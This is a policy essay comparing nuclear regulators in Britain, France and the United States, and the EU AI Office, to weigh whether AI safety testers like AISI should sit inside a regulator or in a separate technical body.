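| Staff | 60.5 | 64.6 | 71.0 | 74.0 | 76.5 |
| Technical support | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
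| External research and support | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

In 2025/26 ONR spent about 74% of its operating budget on staff and 3.5% on technical support. Adding external research brings the share spent on outside work to 6%. Spending on technical support varies a lot from year to year, while staff costs rise steadily. ONR seems to use contractors for particular jobs that come up at irregular intervals.

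ONR's latest accounts show that it spent £4.4 million less than the £8.0 million it had budgeted for technical support. Some reactor design assessments needed the help later than planned, or needed different advice. ONR also used its own staff for some of the work instead, which it couldn't have done without its own reactor specialists. It doesn't say how much of the underspend came from each cause, but it says the effect on the assessments was minimal.

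ONR is known for its in-house experts, but it still depends on outsiders for some difficult work. By December 2025 it had awarded 40 contracts under the 2022 framework, worth £8.39 million including VAT, or about £210,000 on average. Four of them, worth 31% of the total, went to GRS, Germany's technical support organisation for nuclear safety. All four were for reactor physics and fault studies, the analysis of how a reactor behaves when something goes wrong. A small country's AI regulator might similarly pay AISI for tests that it couldn't run itself.

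### The 2025 Taskforce

In 2025 the British government asked the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to examine nuclear regulation. The taskforce reported that November that an overly complex system had helped make nuclear projects slow and expensive, and it made 47 recommendations. The government accepted them all, according to ONR's *Corporate Plan 2026/27* (2026).

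Much of the criticism has little to do with who employs the experts. For example, a nuclear project may need approval from several regulators, which can duplicate each other's work. But some of the criticism applies directly to a regulator that employs many specialists. ONR now promises to be "more proportionate" and "less risk averse", and has admitted that it needs to do more to focus on the most serious risks.

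A regulator with many in-house experts could ask operators for too much. A chemist and a structural engineer might each request another analysis, both sensible, and the operator would pay for both. Such requests can pile up unless someone is responsible for weighing their total cost against the total gain in safety. Outside experts might also ask for too much, but they would have to persuade the regulator first.

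The remedies so far are meant to change how the experts work while keeping them inside the regulator. ONR has used AI to shorten its technical guides by an average of 36%. It is also reviewing its assessment principles to focus them on safety outcomes, and has got operators to commit to simplifying their safety cases. In March 2026 it held the first meeting under a "lead regulator" arrangement, in which one regulator coordinates the others on a project. ONR calls this the first step towards a single UK Commission for Nuclear Regulation.

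A single commission would put more of the decision-making, and presumably more of the experts, in one organisation. The Taskforce's work therefore doesn't support separating Britain's nuclear experts from its regulator. But it does warn anyone designing an AI regulator that somebody senior has to be able to tell the specialists they have seen enough.

Mike Finnerty, ONR's chief executive and chief nuclear inspector, accepts much of the criticism. In S&P Global's *‘Real urgency' for increased regulatory certainty* (2026), he spoke of a "real urgency" for regulators to give companies more certainty and to change how they work. He wants ONR to modernise technically and culturally as Britain plans more reactors.

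In-house expertise can also run short. ONR lists a lack of the right skills, leadership or flexibility among its strategic risks, and says this could lead to slow decisions and poorer work. The previous year it also listed the loss of critical knowledge, and started a project to retain what departing staff know. An integrated regulator has to maintain its expertise every year, even when it has no difficult approvals to consider.

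### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office is the closest thing to an integrated regulator of frontier AI. It is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, so its staff work for the institution that can impose penalties.

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the office to evaluate a model to check whether the developer is following the rules, if the documents the developer has handed over are not enough to tell. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's independent scientific panel. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then ask for source code and for access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means.

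The office's own staff can do the evaluation, or the Commission can appoint outside experts, who must be independent of AI developers and may come from the scientific panel. This resembles the ONR arrangement, in which outsiders may do part of the technical work but the regulator decides how to act on the result.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. The powers are too new for anyone to judge how well the arrangement works.

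The office can withdraw a model from the European market, but it probably has fewer people able to test one than AISI, the British institute, which can only give advice. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, including lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators as well as technologists. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists.

The Commission has looked to contractors to fill part of the gap. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. The contractors were to model particular risks, including cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons and loss of human control, and to develop ways to test AI systems for them.

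Using contractors may be a sensible way to start, because a new regulator can sign a contract faster than it can recruit a team. But ONR spends about £21 on its own staff for every £1 of technical support, and its inspectors are usually experts in the subject they are buying advice on. If the AI Office relies on contractors to design the tests, run them and explain the results, it will legally be an integrated regulator but will in practice be buying its expertise from others. Its progress can be judged by whether it hires enough technical staff to be able to disagree with its contractors.

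### Would developers tell a regulator less?

The main objection to this model is that developers would be less open with a body that could punish them. Ritchie and colleagues report the argument that becoming a regulator would make it harder for AISI to work with companies on the science of AI safety. They think the argument might be even stronger if the Trump administration treated foreign regulation of American models as overreach.

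It is reasonable to worry that companies would share less with testers who worked for a regulator. AISI relies on companies for help that no British law requires, and some of the most useful help may be informal. A researcher at a developer might mention that a model behaved oddly and suggest a test for it. The company's lawyers would probably discourage that conversation if the tester's colleagues could use what was said as evidence for a fine.

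A regulator can replace some of this goodwill with legal duties. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer for refusing access to a model, or for giving incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The Act also lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards before asking for access. But the law can't make researchers volunteer their hunches, and a duty to answer questions works only if somebody asks the right ones, which is another reason for the regulator to have experts on its staff.

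The experience of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) suggests that companies talk to a regulator when they need its permission. In 2025/26 the American reactor company X-energy held six workshops with ONR about its technology, and TerraPower discussed technical matters and the regulatory process with it. Both were potential entrants to the British market. EDF talked to ONR about how it might justify running its old reactors for longer. These companies had good reason to explain their plans early, because an inspector with unanswered questions could delay the project. Under a voluntary scheme, an AI developer can leave such questions unanswered and still release its model on schedule.

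A regulator can also keep working with a company after punishing it. ONR prosecuted Sellafield Ltd, which runs Britain's largest nuclear site, over cyber security failures, and a court fined the company £332,500 in October 2024. In November 2025 ONR checked the company's cyber security against seven outcomes, found good progress and reduced its level of attention by one step. ONR and the company then agreed on five more outcomes for the next two years.

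This evidence comes mostly from ONR's own account of its work, and a regulator can't easily tell how much companies have withheld from it. The evidence does show that a body with the power to prosecute can still have long, detailed technical conversations with the companies it regulates, but not whether those conversations would have been franker without that power.

Unlike EDF, which can't move the Hartlepool power station to another country, an AI developer can decide not to sell a model in Britain. Ritchie and colleagues warn that Britain's fairly small market makes this a real danger if British rules go beyond what companies already do. The need for permission is a weaker incentive when a company can do without the market. The EU has more leverage because its market is larger. A US regulator would have the most, since most of the leading developers are American, but the US has not created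 one.

Keeping AISI separate from the regulator, as Ritchie and colleagues suggest, would protect developers' candour only if AISI withheld some of what it learned from the regulator. If it passed everything on, developers would soon treat the two bodies as one. But if it withheld the most worrying information, the regulator would make decisions without the best evidence in the country.

Parliament could deal with the problem more directly, and keep the experts inside the regulator, by limiting how the regulator uses what developers tell it. For example, the law could let the regulator use information a developer volunteers to decide whether a model is safe to release, but not to fine the developer for a problem it has disclosed. Developers would still have a reason to hide anything that might delay a release, so the law would also have to penalise concealment.

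## The case for a separate technical body

Limiting what a regulator can do with developers' information would leave another problem. The regulator has to defend its decisions, and it also controls the experts who might show that they were wrong. Suppose its testers discover that a model their managers had already approved is much better at hacking than the testers had thought. Without ordering a cover-up, those managers could delay the finding or play it down by asking for another round of tests or a milder summary.

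People who favour a separate technical body want assessment to be done by someone other than whoever must defend the decision. They also think that experts who can't punish anyone will find it easier to do research and win developers' trust. France organised nuclear safety this way for about two decades, then merged most of its experts into the regulator in January 2025, so its experience offers some evidence on both arrangements.

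### The Tony Blair Institute's two proposals

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) applies this thinking to AISI. The think tank produced the paper with people from industry, universities and civil society while the government was drafting an AI bill. The paper argues that Parliament should make AISI an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but don't run from day to day. AISI would advise the government, existing regulators and the public, with "operational freedom and limited political control".

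AISI would improve the science of evaluation, promote international standards and help outside assessors check models and developers' safety practices. Developers would have to make sure their models were safe, probably by paying private assessors, and AISI would work out what a good assessment looks like. AISI could test models itself when that helped the science, but it wouldn't run every test the law required.

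The paper argues that AISI should not become a regulator, because it would lose its position as a trusted technical body. It compares AISI to NIST in the United States and to Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which sets measurement standards. But AISI's findings could harm a company in a way that accurate measurement standards seldom do. A company could lose a great deal if AISI found that its new model helped people attack hospitals, even though AISI couldn't fine it.

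The paper also argues that a statute matters, because the government had meant to make an earlier body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, independent but never did. The Tony Blair Institute thinks this made the centre less effective. It prefers the British model of the National Data Guardian, who is legally independent of the health department and issues guidance but has no power to punish, since enforcement is left to the Information Commissioner's Office.

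The institute thought Britain might eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI, and reported disagreement about how soon. It argued for caution partly on the grounds that the models of 2024 posed limited risks. That argument is much weaker now, because less than two years later Mythos Preview completed an entire simulated attack on a business. But a government could accept that it needs a regulator now and still keep AISI separate from it.

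A bigger difficulty is that the paper also proposes that AISI share relevant information with existing regulators, partly so that they can hold developers to their safety commitments. That would weaken the trust that separation is supposed to protect. Staying out of regulation does not guarantee access either, since Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September 2026.

Money could be another obstacle, because even an excellent technical body is of limited use to regulators who can't afford the staff to question its advice. As of 2024, the government had allocated £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade, and £10 million to help existing regulators build their own AI skills.

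The institute had earlier proposed a more ambitious body called "Sentinel", a national laboratory for testing, understanding and controlling advanced AI, led by a technical expert and free to hire quickly. The institute said it would be better not to fund Sentinel at all than to give it too little money to make a difference, and noted that Google DeepMind had been spending about £1 billion a year before its merger with another part of Google. Companies would give the laboratory the code and other details of their models, at first voluntarily and perhaps later by law. Sentinel would become the "brain" of a British regulator, and eventually of an international one.

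The reasoning behind Sentinel was that research and regulation had to develop together, because nobody yet understood AI models well enough to write settled rules for them. But in the later paper, from 2024, the institute was more worried about how regulating would affect the researchers. A government could meet both concerns by having a laboratory do the research and advise a separate regulator, which would make the decisions. France had roughly that arrangement for its nuclear industry.

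### How ASN and IRSN divided the work

Until 2002, French nuclear experts were much less independent, because they belonged to a department of the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), which ran nuclear facilities of its own. That year they joined a new public institute, the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN), which had no ties to the CEA. Lorino (2024), in *Gouvernance de la sûreté nucléaire en France*, traces the change to public anger in 1986 and 1987, when the authorities were not open about fallout from the Chernobyl accident. In 2006 a law turned the industry ministry's nuclear safety directorate into an independent regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN). Five commissioners ran ASN, each serving a single six-year term.

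ASN had about 500 staff and IRSN about 1,800. IRSN's director general, Jean-Christophe Niel, told parliament's science and technology office, OPECST, in November 2024 that advising ASN took up only 25 to 30% of IRSN's work. Another 40% was research, and the rest was radiation monitoring and support for other authorities. Niel explained that the assessors drew on this research and that their assessments suggested new research (OPECST, *Compte rendu n° 196*, 2024).

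Suppose that EDF, which also runs France's nuclear power stations, wanted to keep a reactor going beyond its fortieth year. Under the old system the file would have moved like this:

1. EDF sent its evidence to ASN, and ASN's staff sent IRSN a referral, a set of questions they wanted it to answer.
2. IRSN's specialists examined the evidence. On complex cases they met EDF with ASN's staff in the room.
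3. IRSN gave ASN a written opinion, which summarised a longer technical report. ASN could also consult a standing group of experts, whose members came from universities, campaign groups, operators and foreign regulators.
4. ASN decided what EDF had to do. It didn't have to follow IRSN's advice.

From March 2016, IRSN published its opinions on its own website in batches, without pairing each one with ASN's decision, so the public could read the experts' views while ASN was still considering the case. In 2024, IRSN delivered 399 pieces of work to ASN, including 179 expert opinions, according to ASNR (2025), the authority that has since replaced both bodies.

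Lorino thinks this protected the regulator as well as the experts. Shutting down a typical reactor costs about €1.2 million a day, and the country needs the electricity, so ASN was always under some pressure to keep reactors running. IRSN could study the risks under less pressure, and its opinion gave ASN a reason to resist. The opinions were also easy to publish, because they were already formal documents sent from one organisation to another.

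The CGT, one of France's main trade union confederations, argues in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN* that the decision-maker must not control the risk assessment that comes before a decision. It says other countries recognise this principle for health and environmental risks.

Defenders of the old system could point to its record. Lorino counts twenty years without a serious incident. Niel said that every audit, including those by parliament, had found that the system worked well. He had run ASN's staff for ten years before moving to IRSN, although he was by then speaking for an institute that would cease to exist eight weeks later. The safety record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because serious reactor accidents are rare under any arrangement. Britain's reactors also avoided one over those two decades, with a regulator that employed its own experts.

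### A merger by one vote

The government proposed merging ASN and IRSN in February 2023, as it prepared for a new generation of reactors. According to its full title, the eventual law was meant to meet the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry.

Supporters included ASN's president, Bernard Doroszczuk, who expected a faster response in an emergency if experts and decision-makers worked in one organisation, according to an Assemblée nationale record. Fellow commissioner Olivier Dubois thought researchers would hear more easily about problems that inspectors noticed on site, such as deteriorating concrete.

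IRSN was separate from the regulator, but the government supervised it. A supporter of the bill also used independence as an argument for the merger, telling an Assemblée nationale committee that it would free the experts from ministers by moving them into an independent authority. This is a fair point, and it applies to AISI too, because separating experts from a regulator does little for their independence if they then work for a minister.

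Opponents suspected that the government mostly wanted an easier regulator. The deputy Maxime Laisney eventually obtained the report that had led President Macron to choose a merger. In his reading, the president wanted to gain more control over civil nuclear decisions and accommodate operators who wanted slightly less demanding safety rules. That is a political opponent's interpretation, but the government had helped to create the suspicion because, as Lorino complains, it never clearly set out its reasons for public debate.

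Deputies rejected the merger in 2023. The government tried again, and the following year they passed it by 260 votes to 259. Lorino says most experts, elected representatives and trade unionists had advised against it. The merger became law on 21 May 2024.

The narrow majority gave parliament a chance to add protections. The original bill had left the separation of assessment from decision to the new authority's internal rules. Armand, Albertini and Roseren tried to restore that wording in *Amendement n° CD185*, but withdrew it before it was debated. The law itself now distinguishes the people who assess a file from those who prepare the decision. The Senate also required the authority to present its draft rules to OPECST. The government disliked this requirement and the Assemblée nationale removed it, but a joint committee of both houses put it back.

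Because of IRSN's legal status, the French government had to argue in public for over a year before it could abolish the institute. By contrast, Britain's prime minister moved AISI to another department by announcement. A statute would give an AI testing body protection similar to IRSN's, which is worth having even though a determined government can eventually overcome it.

### Keeping assessment apart inside ASNR

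The merged body, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR), opened on 1 January 2025. It took in most of IRSN, but IRSN's defence experts went to the armed forces ministry and its radiation badge service went to the CEA. Three weeks later the new commissioners adopted ASNR's internal rules in *Décision n° 2025-DC-005* (2025).

EDF's request would now go to a case team. The team's coordinator agrees the questions with a lead expert and sends a referral to the head of the relevant expert department. Nobody on the case team may join the expert team. The manager who signs off the experts' opinion must not have handled or supervised the case, or be likely to take or propose the decision. The case team then uses the opinion to draft a decision for the commissioners or an official acting on their behalf.

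The two teams still talk regularly and tell each other about their contacts with the operator. In an emergency, or when there is another pressing need, the decision-maker can act before the experts have finished, but has to warn both teams first.

Staff representatives disliked the first draft of these rules. It described assessments as "orders" six times, which implied that experts only answered other people's questions. The final version lets senior experts ask for a referral on a danger that nobody has raised. If the danger is serious enough, they can start an assessment themselves after talking to the other managers concerned. This power would be valuable to AI testers too, since the most important finding may be about something nobody thought to test.

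The rules separate experts from case officers on each file, so an engineer can be an expert on one reactor and prepare the decision on the next. At a hearing on the draft, Laisney asked why ASNR didn't put the two roles in different units with different bosses. ASNR's president, Pierre-Marie Abadie, refused (OPECST, *Compte rendu n° 201*, 2025). He said that both jobs needed engineers with the same skills, and that he didn't want sealed-off units that communicated only through formal procedures. He added that some groups, such as the specialists in human and organisational factors, were too small to split.

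Abadie's point about small groups would apply more strongly to AI, where a whole country may have only a handful of people who can run a particular test. But separating people by file has a weakness, because an expert who embarrasses a colleague this year could be working for that colleague next year. Rules about who signs the opinion can't control whom the signatory hopes to please. IRSN's experts, by contrast, had their own director general, and nobody at ASN managed them.

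ASNR also changed when the public sees an expert opinion. Under the old system, IRSN could publish its opinions without asking ASN. ASNR normally publishes the opinion with the decision, although the commissioners can agree to release it earlier, for example to help the public take part in a consultation. Abadie argued that publishing the two together makes ASNR's work easier to follow, and readers can compare them straight away. But readers then learn about the experts' concerns only after the commissioners have decided and prepared their answer.

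ASNR must publish opinions that don't lead to a decision, but the rules set no deadline for doing so. Several members of OPECST asked for one. Abadie preferred to leave the timing to internal procedures, because changing the formal rules is cumbersome.

### Nearly two years on

In November 2024 Niel warned that ASNR might not be able to function properly by January. In mid-January 2025 Abadie told OPECST that it was up and running. ASNR's *Les acteurs du contrôle de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection* (2026) reports that its commissioners met 48 times in 2025, issued 19 opinions and took 29 decisions. The system therefore kept working, but finding out whether decisions have become faster or better would require a comparison with similar cases at ASN.

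Niel had also stressed the need to keep skilled staff. About 1,600 people from IRSN and 500 from ASN were due to join the new authority, which had 2,126 staff at the end of 2025, so numbers did not collapse. But the total can hide a lot of turnover, since a new graduate counts the same as the veteran they replaced. ASNR also reports that its ethics adviser gave 21 opinions in 2025 on people's next career moves. These cover only cases referred to the adviser, so they don't show how many experts left.

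Parts of the merger have been slow. ASNR's ethics committee, which is meant to help protect the impartiality of its experts, first met on 11 December 2025, almost a year after the authority opened. Former ASN officials and former IRSN employees still have different kinds of contract, and talks on bringing their working conditions closer together are due to last until 2027. In February 2026 ASNR advertised for social researchers to study what makes organisational change succeed, according to a notice in France's official tender bulletin, BOAMP (2026).

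ASNR was short of money at the start. Doroszczuk had calculated that the first budget would leave it €19.4 million below the €158.1 million it needed for running costs, investment and grants. France still had no national budget for the year in January 2025, and Abadie said the temporary arrangements left ASNR without enough operating money, although they didn't threaten salaries.

Research looked especially vulnerable. Niel told OPECST that many nuclear regulators pay for research but none did its own, and he worried that ASNR would neglect research in favour of assessments and decisions. ASNR has continued to do research so far. World Nuclear News' *ASNR opens passive safety system testing facility* (2026) reports that in November 2026 it opened new facilities at Cadarache, in southern France, to study passive safety systems, which are designed to work without power or an operator's help.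 But such facilities take years to plan and build, so they may reflect IRSN's priorities more than ASNR's. The projects ASNR starts, and those it cuts when money is short, will be better evidence of its commitment to research.

The merger hasn't ended the need to hire outside help either. ASNR has more than 2,000 staff, many of them researchers. Yet in October 2026 it was looking for an independent firm to examine EDF's environmental impact study for two new reactors at Gravelines, on the north coast, according to La Lettre's *L'ASNR cherche un appui technique sur le dossier des EPR2 de Gravelines* (2026).

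Laisney had feared that operators would be less open with experts who worked for the regulator. The commissioners asked the large operators about this before the merger and found them unconcerned. This is weak evidence, because few companies would tell their regulator that they planned to hide things from it.

In March 2026, ASNR's board called the authority "fully operational" and said that its in-house expertise was the basis of its technical autonomy (ASNR, 2026). Most of the evidence supports the first claim. The opponents mainly predicted that decision-makers would pressure the experts, which is harder to observe.

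Figures on staff, meetings and publications can't show whether somebody softened an expert opinion before it was published. Readers can compare each published opinion with the decision that came with it, but a softened opinion looks like any other. An investigator would need to compare drafts with final versions and interview the people who wrote them. It would also help to know how often the commissioners reject their experts' advice, and whether ASN did so more often before the merger. If the rate fell sharply afterwards, that could mean the experts and commissioners understood each other better, or the experts had learned what the commissioners wanted to hear.

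ASN could have put pressure on IRSN too, but it would have had to persuade another organisation's managers, who had their own reputation to protect and could publish without its permission. A manager inside ASNR can apply pressure in an informal conversation with a colleague. The French case therefore shows how separation is supposed to protect experts and what a merger removes, but not yet how much difference this makes to the advice.

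### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

IRSN had no power to punish EDF, but ASN did, and it could order EDF to shut down a reactor. EDF had a strong reason to answer IRSN's questions, because a critical opinion from IRSN could lead ASN to impose expensive conditions. IRSN's access to information is therefore weak evidence that a technical body can win companies' cooperation on its own. If Britain adopted the Tony Blair Institute's plan without creating a regulator for frontier AI, its technical body would have no equivalent of ASN to give companies that reason to cooperate.

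A separate body also needs somebody who has to respond to its advice. When IRSN published a worrying opinion, ASN had to decide what to do, and people could judge ASN's decision against the advice. Nobody has to answer AISI's warnings. Parliament could partly fill this gap by requiring developers to reply to each warning within a fixed time, and ministers to say whether they accept the reply. This would give the advice some force without turning AISI into a regulator.

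A government doesn't have to create the technical body and the independent regulator at the same time. France set up IRSN four years before ASN became independent. But the ministry's directorate regulated the industry in the meantime, so IRSN always had a decision-maker to advise.

The nuclear industry also had fairly settled rules. ASN and IRSN could disagree about a reactor while broadly agreeing on what a safe one looks like, so assessment could be kept separate from the decision. That is harder for AISI while it has no agreed limits to test against. An institute can report as fact that a model can complete a 32-step attack, but if it says the model is too dangerous to release, it is already making part of the decision. If it also chose the threshold for "too dangerous", it will have a reputation to defend when someone argues that the threshold was wrong. A separate AI body could then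 develop the same conflict of interest that separation was meant to prevent.

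## The 1974 breakup of the US Atomic Energy Commission

The United States debated separating its nuclear regulator from the people promoting nuclear power decades before France debated separating its regulator from its nuclear experts. Until January 1975, US regulators and promoters both worked for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Congress then moved the regulators to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but left the national laboratories with the promoters. When the NRC needs a large experiment, it usually has to pay those laboratories to run it.

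### One agency with three jobs

Congress created the AEC in 1946 to take over the atomic bomb programme and its laboratories. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the AEC responsible for encouraging the new industry, doing research for it and keeping it safe. People soon suggested splitting these jobs between agencies, but according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short official history of nuclear regulation, this seemed premature while the technology was at an early stage.

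American utilities bought 4 nuclear plants in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, and the utilities complained bitterly.

The plants were also getting much bigger. Companies had only run reactors of 200 megawatts or less but were ordering ones of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, so designers had to extrapolate. AEC experts trusted a small reactor's containment building, the strong shell around the reactor, to hold in the radioactive material even if the core melted. In 1967 a task force led by William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory warned that containment might fail if the emergency cooling failed. Public safety now depended heavily on cooling systems that nobody had tested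 at close to full size.

The AEC's regulators wanted experiments to find out whether those systems worked, but the research was run by the Division of Reactor Development, whose main job was to develop new reactors. The NRC historian J. Samuel Walker describes in *Containing the Atom* (1992) how three advisory panels pressed the AEC to fix this by the summer of 1965. One panel complained of a "serious lack of interaction" between the researchers and the regulators, who worked in separate places. A member of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who reviewed reactor applications, thought the safety research was about ten years out of date.

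The AEC spent about $24 million on safety research in fiscal year 1963. By 1966 it expected to spend $35.4 million, which still didn't cover every test the advisers wanted. The AEC set up a committee of regulators and developers to coordinate the programme. Walker reports that the committee met fourteen times in four months and agreed that setting priorities was essential, but didn't follow through.

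The regulators particularly needed results from the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT). In 1963 the company running the AEC's Idaho test site began a $19.4 million programme to build a small reactor, cut off its cooling water and watch the fuel melt. The AEC hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965. But commercial designers switched to a different metal for the tubes that hold the fuel, so the LOFT team had to change its design and redo its safety studies.

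Milton Shaw took over the development division in late 1964 and then stopped construction when it was about 10% complete. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024) explains that Shaw, a former aide to the head of the nuclear navy, thought unreliable parts would spoil the results. He also saw little point in studying each moment of a meltdown that good engineering should prevent.

Shaw was right that a badly built experiment can mislead people, but the regulators already had applications to decide, and they doubted that the untested safety systems in them would work. Meanwhile the AEC moved money from LOFT and other safety projects to the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses. The regulators objected, but Idaho National Laboratory notes that they had no research budget of their own. A division with other priorities could therefore keep postponing the experiments they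 asked for.

The delays also hurt the laboratory. Layoffs continued into 1971, and some staff came to believe that Shaw's managers were getting rid of people who disagreed with the official view. The laboratory's history doesn't establish whether they were right. But a regulator that relies on a laboratory's judgement has reason to worry if staff even suspect that they could lose their jobs for disagreeing.

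### The emergency cooling dispute

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive material in it continues to decay. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, this heat can melt the fuel. An emergency core cooling system is supposed to get more water to the fuel in time.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling with an electrically heated model reactor called Semiscale. Its core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break.

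The researchers hadn't expected this result, so their methods for predicting what happens in such an accident might be wrong. The AEC was relying on these predictions because it couldn't test a full-size reactor to destruction. The result didn't prove that the cooling system in a real reactor would fail, because the model differed from a power reactor in size and design, including the channels that carried the water.

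Utilities were facing power shortages and wanted faster licensing, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was trying to win President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. According to the NRC's history, the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even withheld information from the congressional committee that oversaw it. An agency with no interest in building reactors could have published the results and taken time to investigate.

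The AEC did act on the results. In June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem, it published interim criteria that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could produce. The limits would force some plants to cut their power.

The test results became public anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group founded two years earlier, called the criteria vague, and critics wanted all 11 operating plants shut down. Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the group's doubts but didn't endorse its alarming language. The AEC decided to settle the matter at a public hearing.

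The hearing began in early 1972, took up 135 days over a year and a half, and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. The AEC had hoped to resolve the technical questions once, instead of arguing about them every time it licensed a plant. But the testimony revealed that its own experts disagreed about the value of the interim criteria, and the dispute reached the front pages.

In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*, Siess (1972) told the AEC on behalf of its advisory committee on reactor safety that neither the committee's members nor their staff should take part in the hearing. The committee wanted to give the public its advice only in written reports that represented a consensus. This kept it out of a public dispute, but it also meant nobody at the hearing could ask its members where they disagreed.

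The reactor makers had produced some of the evidence. Leyse (2018), in *NRC Cherry-Picking in the Post-Fukushima Era*, says the AEC had paid Westinghouse and General Electric to test their own emergency cooling systems in the late 1960s. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had opposed the AEC in the dispute, published the piece on its website. The AEC needed people without a stake in the results to check such tests, even if the companies ran them honestly.

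Leeper (1973), in *How safe are reactor emergency cooling systems?*, defended the AEC's position, arguing that computer simulations, backed by a variety of experiments, gave good reason to expect the systems to work. The AEC argued that the law required "reasonable assurance" of safety, not a guarantee, and that none of the experts its opponents relied on supported the opponents' demand to shut down twenty plants or cut their power.

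A federal appeals court sided with the AEC in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Robinson, 1975). The judge pointed out that a regulator could hardly improve its rules if it had to close plants whenever a witness criticised the existing ones. An AI regulator would have the same problem if every public doubt about a test forced it to withdraw the models that had passed. But the court reviewed only whether the AEC had acted lawfully and reasonably, not whether the cooling systems worked.

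The final rule kept three of the four interim criteria but reworded them. The NRC's history calls the revisions small but important. The laboratory scientists' doubts therefore seem to have led to modest technical changes. The doubts hurt the AEC's credibility much more, because the agency wanted more reactors and had hidden a worrying result about their safety.

Working for the government could make a critic more persuasive. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, of the AEC-funded Lawrence Livermore laboratory, challenged the AEC's radiation limits. They estimated that if everyone in the country received the permitted dose, there would be 17,000 more cancer cases a year, a figure they later raised to 32,000. Most specialists agreed with the AEC that the two men had greatly overstated the danger. Even so, in 1971 the AEC proposed cutting permitted releases from nuclear plants about a hundredfold,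 partly to reassure the public.

### What Congress moved in 1974

Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, but safety was only one reason to break it up. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 had created an energy crisis, and Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably do it faster. People who thought the AEC was too soft on the industry and people who thought it was too slow could both support a split.

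The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* became law on 11 October and abolished the AEC. It divided the work like this:

| The AEC's work | Where it went |
|---|---|
| Licensing reactors and regulating safety | NRC, along with the staff who did it |
| Hearing licensing cases and appeals | NRC |
| Research to check safety claims | A new research office in the NRC |
| Developing reactors, including breeders | Energy Research and Development Administration |
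| National laboratories and basic research | Energy Research and Development Administration |
| Nuclear weapons and naval reactors | Energy Research and Development Administration |

The Energy Research and Development Administration also took on research into coal, solar power and other energy sources. It was short-lived, and the U.S. Code records that its functions passed to the Secretary of Energy, who heads the Department of Energy created in 1977.

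The NRC has five commissioners, and no more than three can come from the same political party. They serve five-year terms, and the Act says the president may remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office. The president also chooses which of them is chairman and can replace the chairman at any time.

Congress also had to decide who would do the regulator's research. If the NRC had received none of the researchers, its staff would have depended on others as much as the AEC's regulators had. But giving it its own laboratories would have meant breaking up the existing ones or building expensive copies.

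The Act instead created an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research inside the NRC. The office can recommend research, do it or pay someone else to do it. The Act describes the purpose as "confirmatory assessment", which means checking the safety claims behind a licence. The office got some of the AEC's staff but no national laboratory.

To make up for this, Congress required other federal agencies to supply "such research services as the Commission deems necessary and requests", which the NRC must pay for. The agencies must also help it set research priorities and give it information and access to their facilities. These duties were still in the U.S. Code in 2020.

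The breakup fixed the most obvious weakness of the old system. In the 1960s, a regulator who wanted LOFT finished had to persuade Shaw's division to spend its own money on it. After 1974, the regulators had their own research office, which could order the work and pay for it.

### How the NRC buys an experiment

An order can start with an NRC reviewer who doesn't know whether to trust a company's computer model of an accident. Under the Act, the work then goes through these steps:

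1. The reviewer's office recommends research to answer the question.
2. The research office decides what experiment or analysis is needed, and whether to do it itself or buy it.
3. If it needs a national laboratory, it asks the Department of Energy. The two agree where the job fits among the laboratory's other work.
4. The laboratory does the work and the NRC pays for it.
5. NRC staff judge what the results mean for the reactor, and the NRC makes the licensing decision.

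A laboratory might supply the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with measurements, a better computer code or a specialist's opinion. The NRC has to be an intelligent customer for this work, so it needs many of the skills of an integrated regulator even when a laboratory runs the experiment.

LOFT finally ran under this arrangement in December 1978, when the NRC deliberately broke the small Idaho reactor's cooling system to see whether the emergency system would take over. Time reported that the test cost $10 million and that some 200 scientists and technicians attended. Critics had complained that nobody had done a real test of a core cooling system in 27 years of atomic power.

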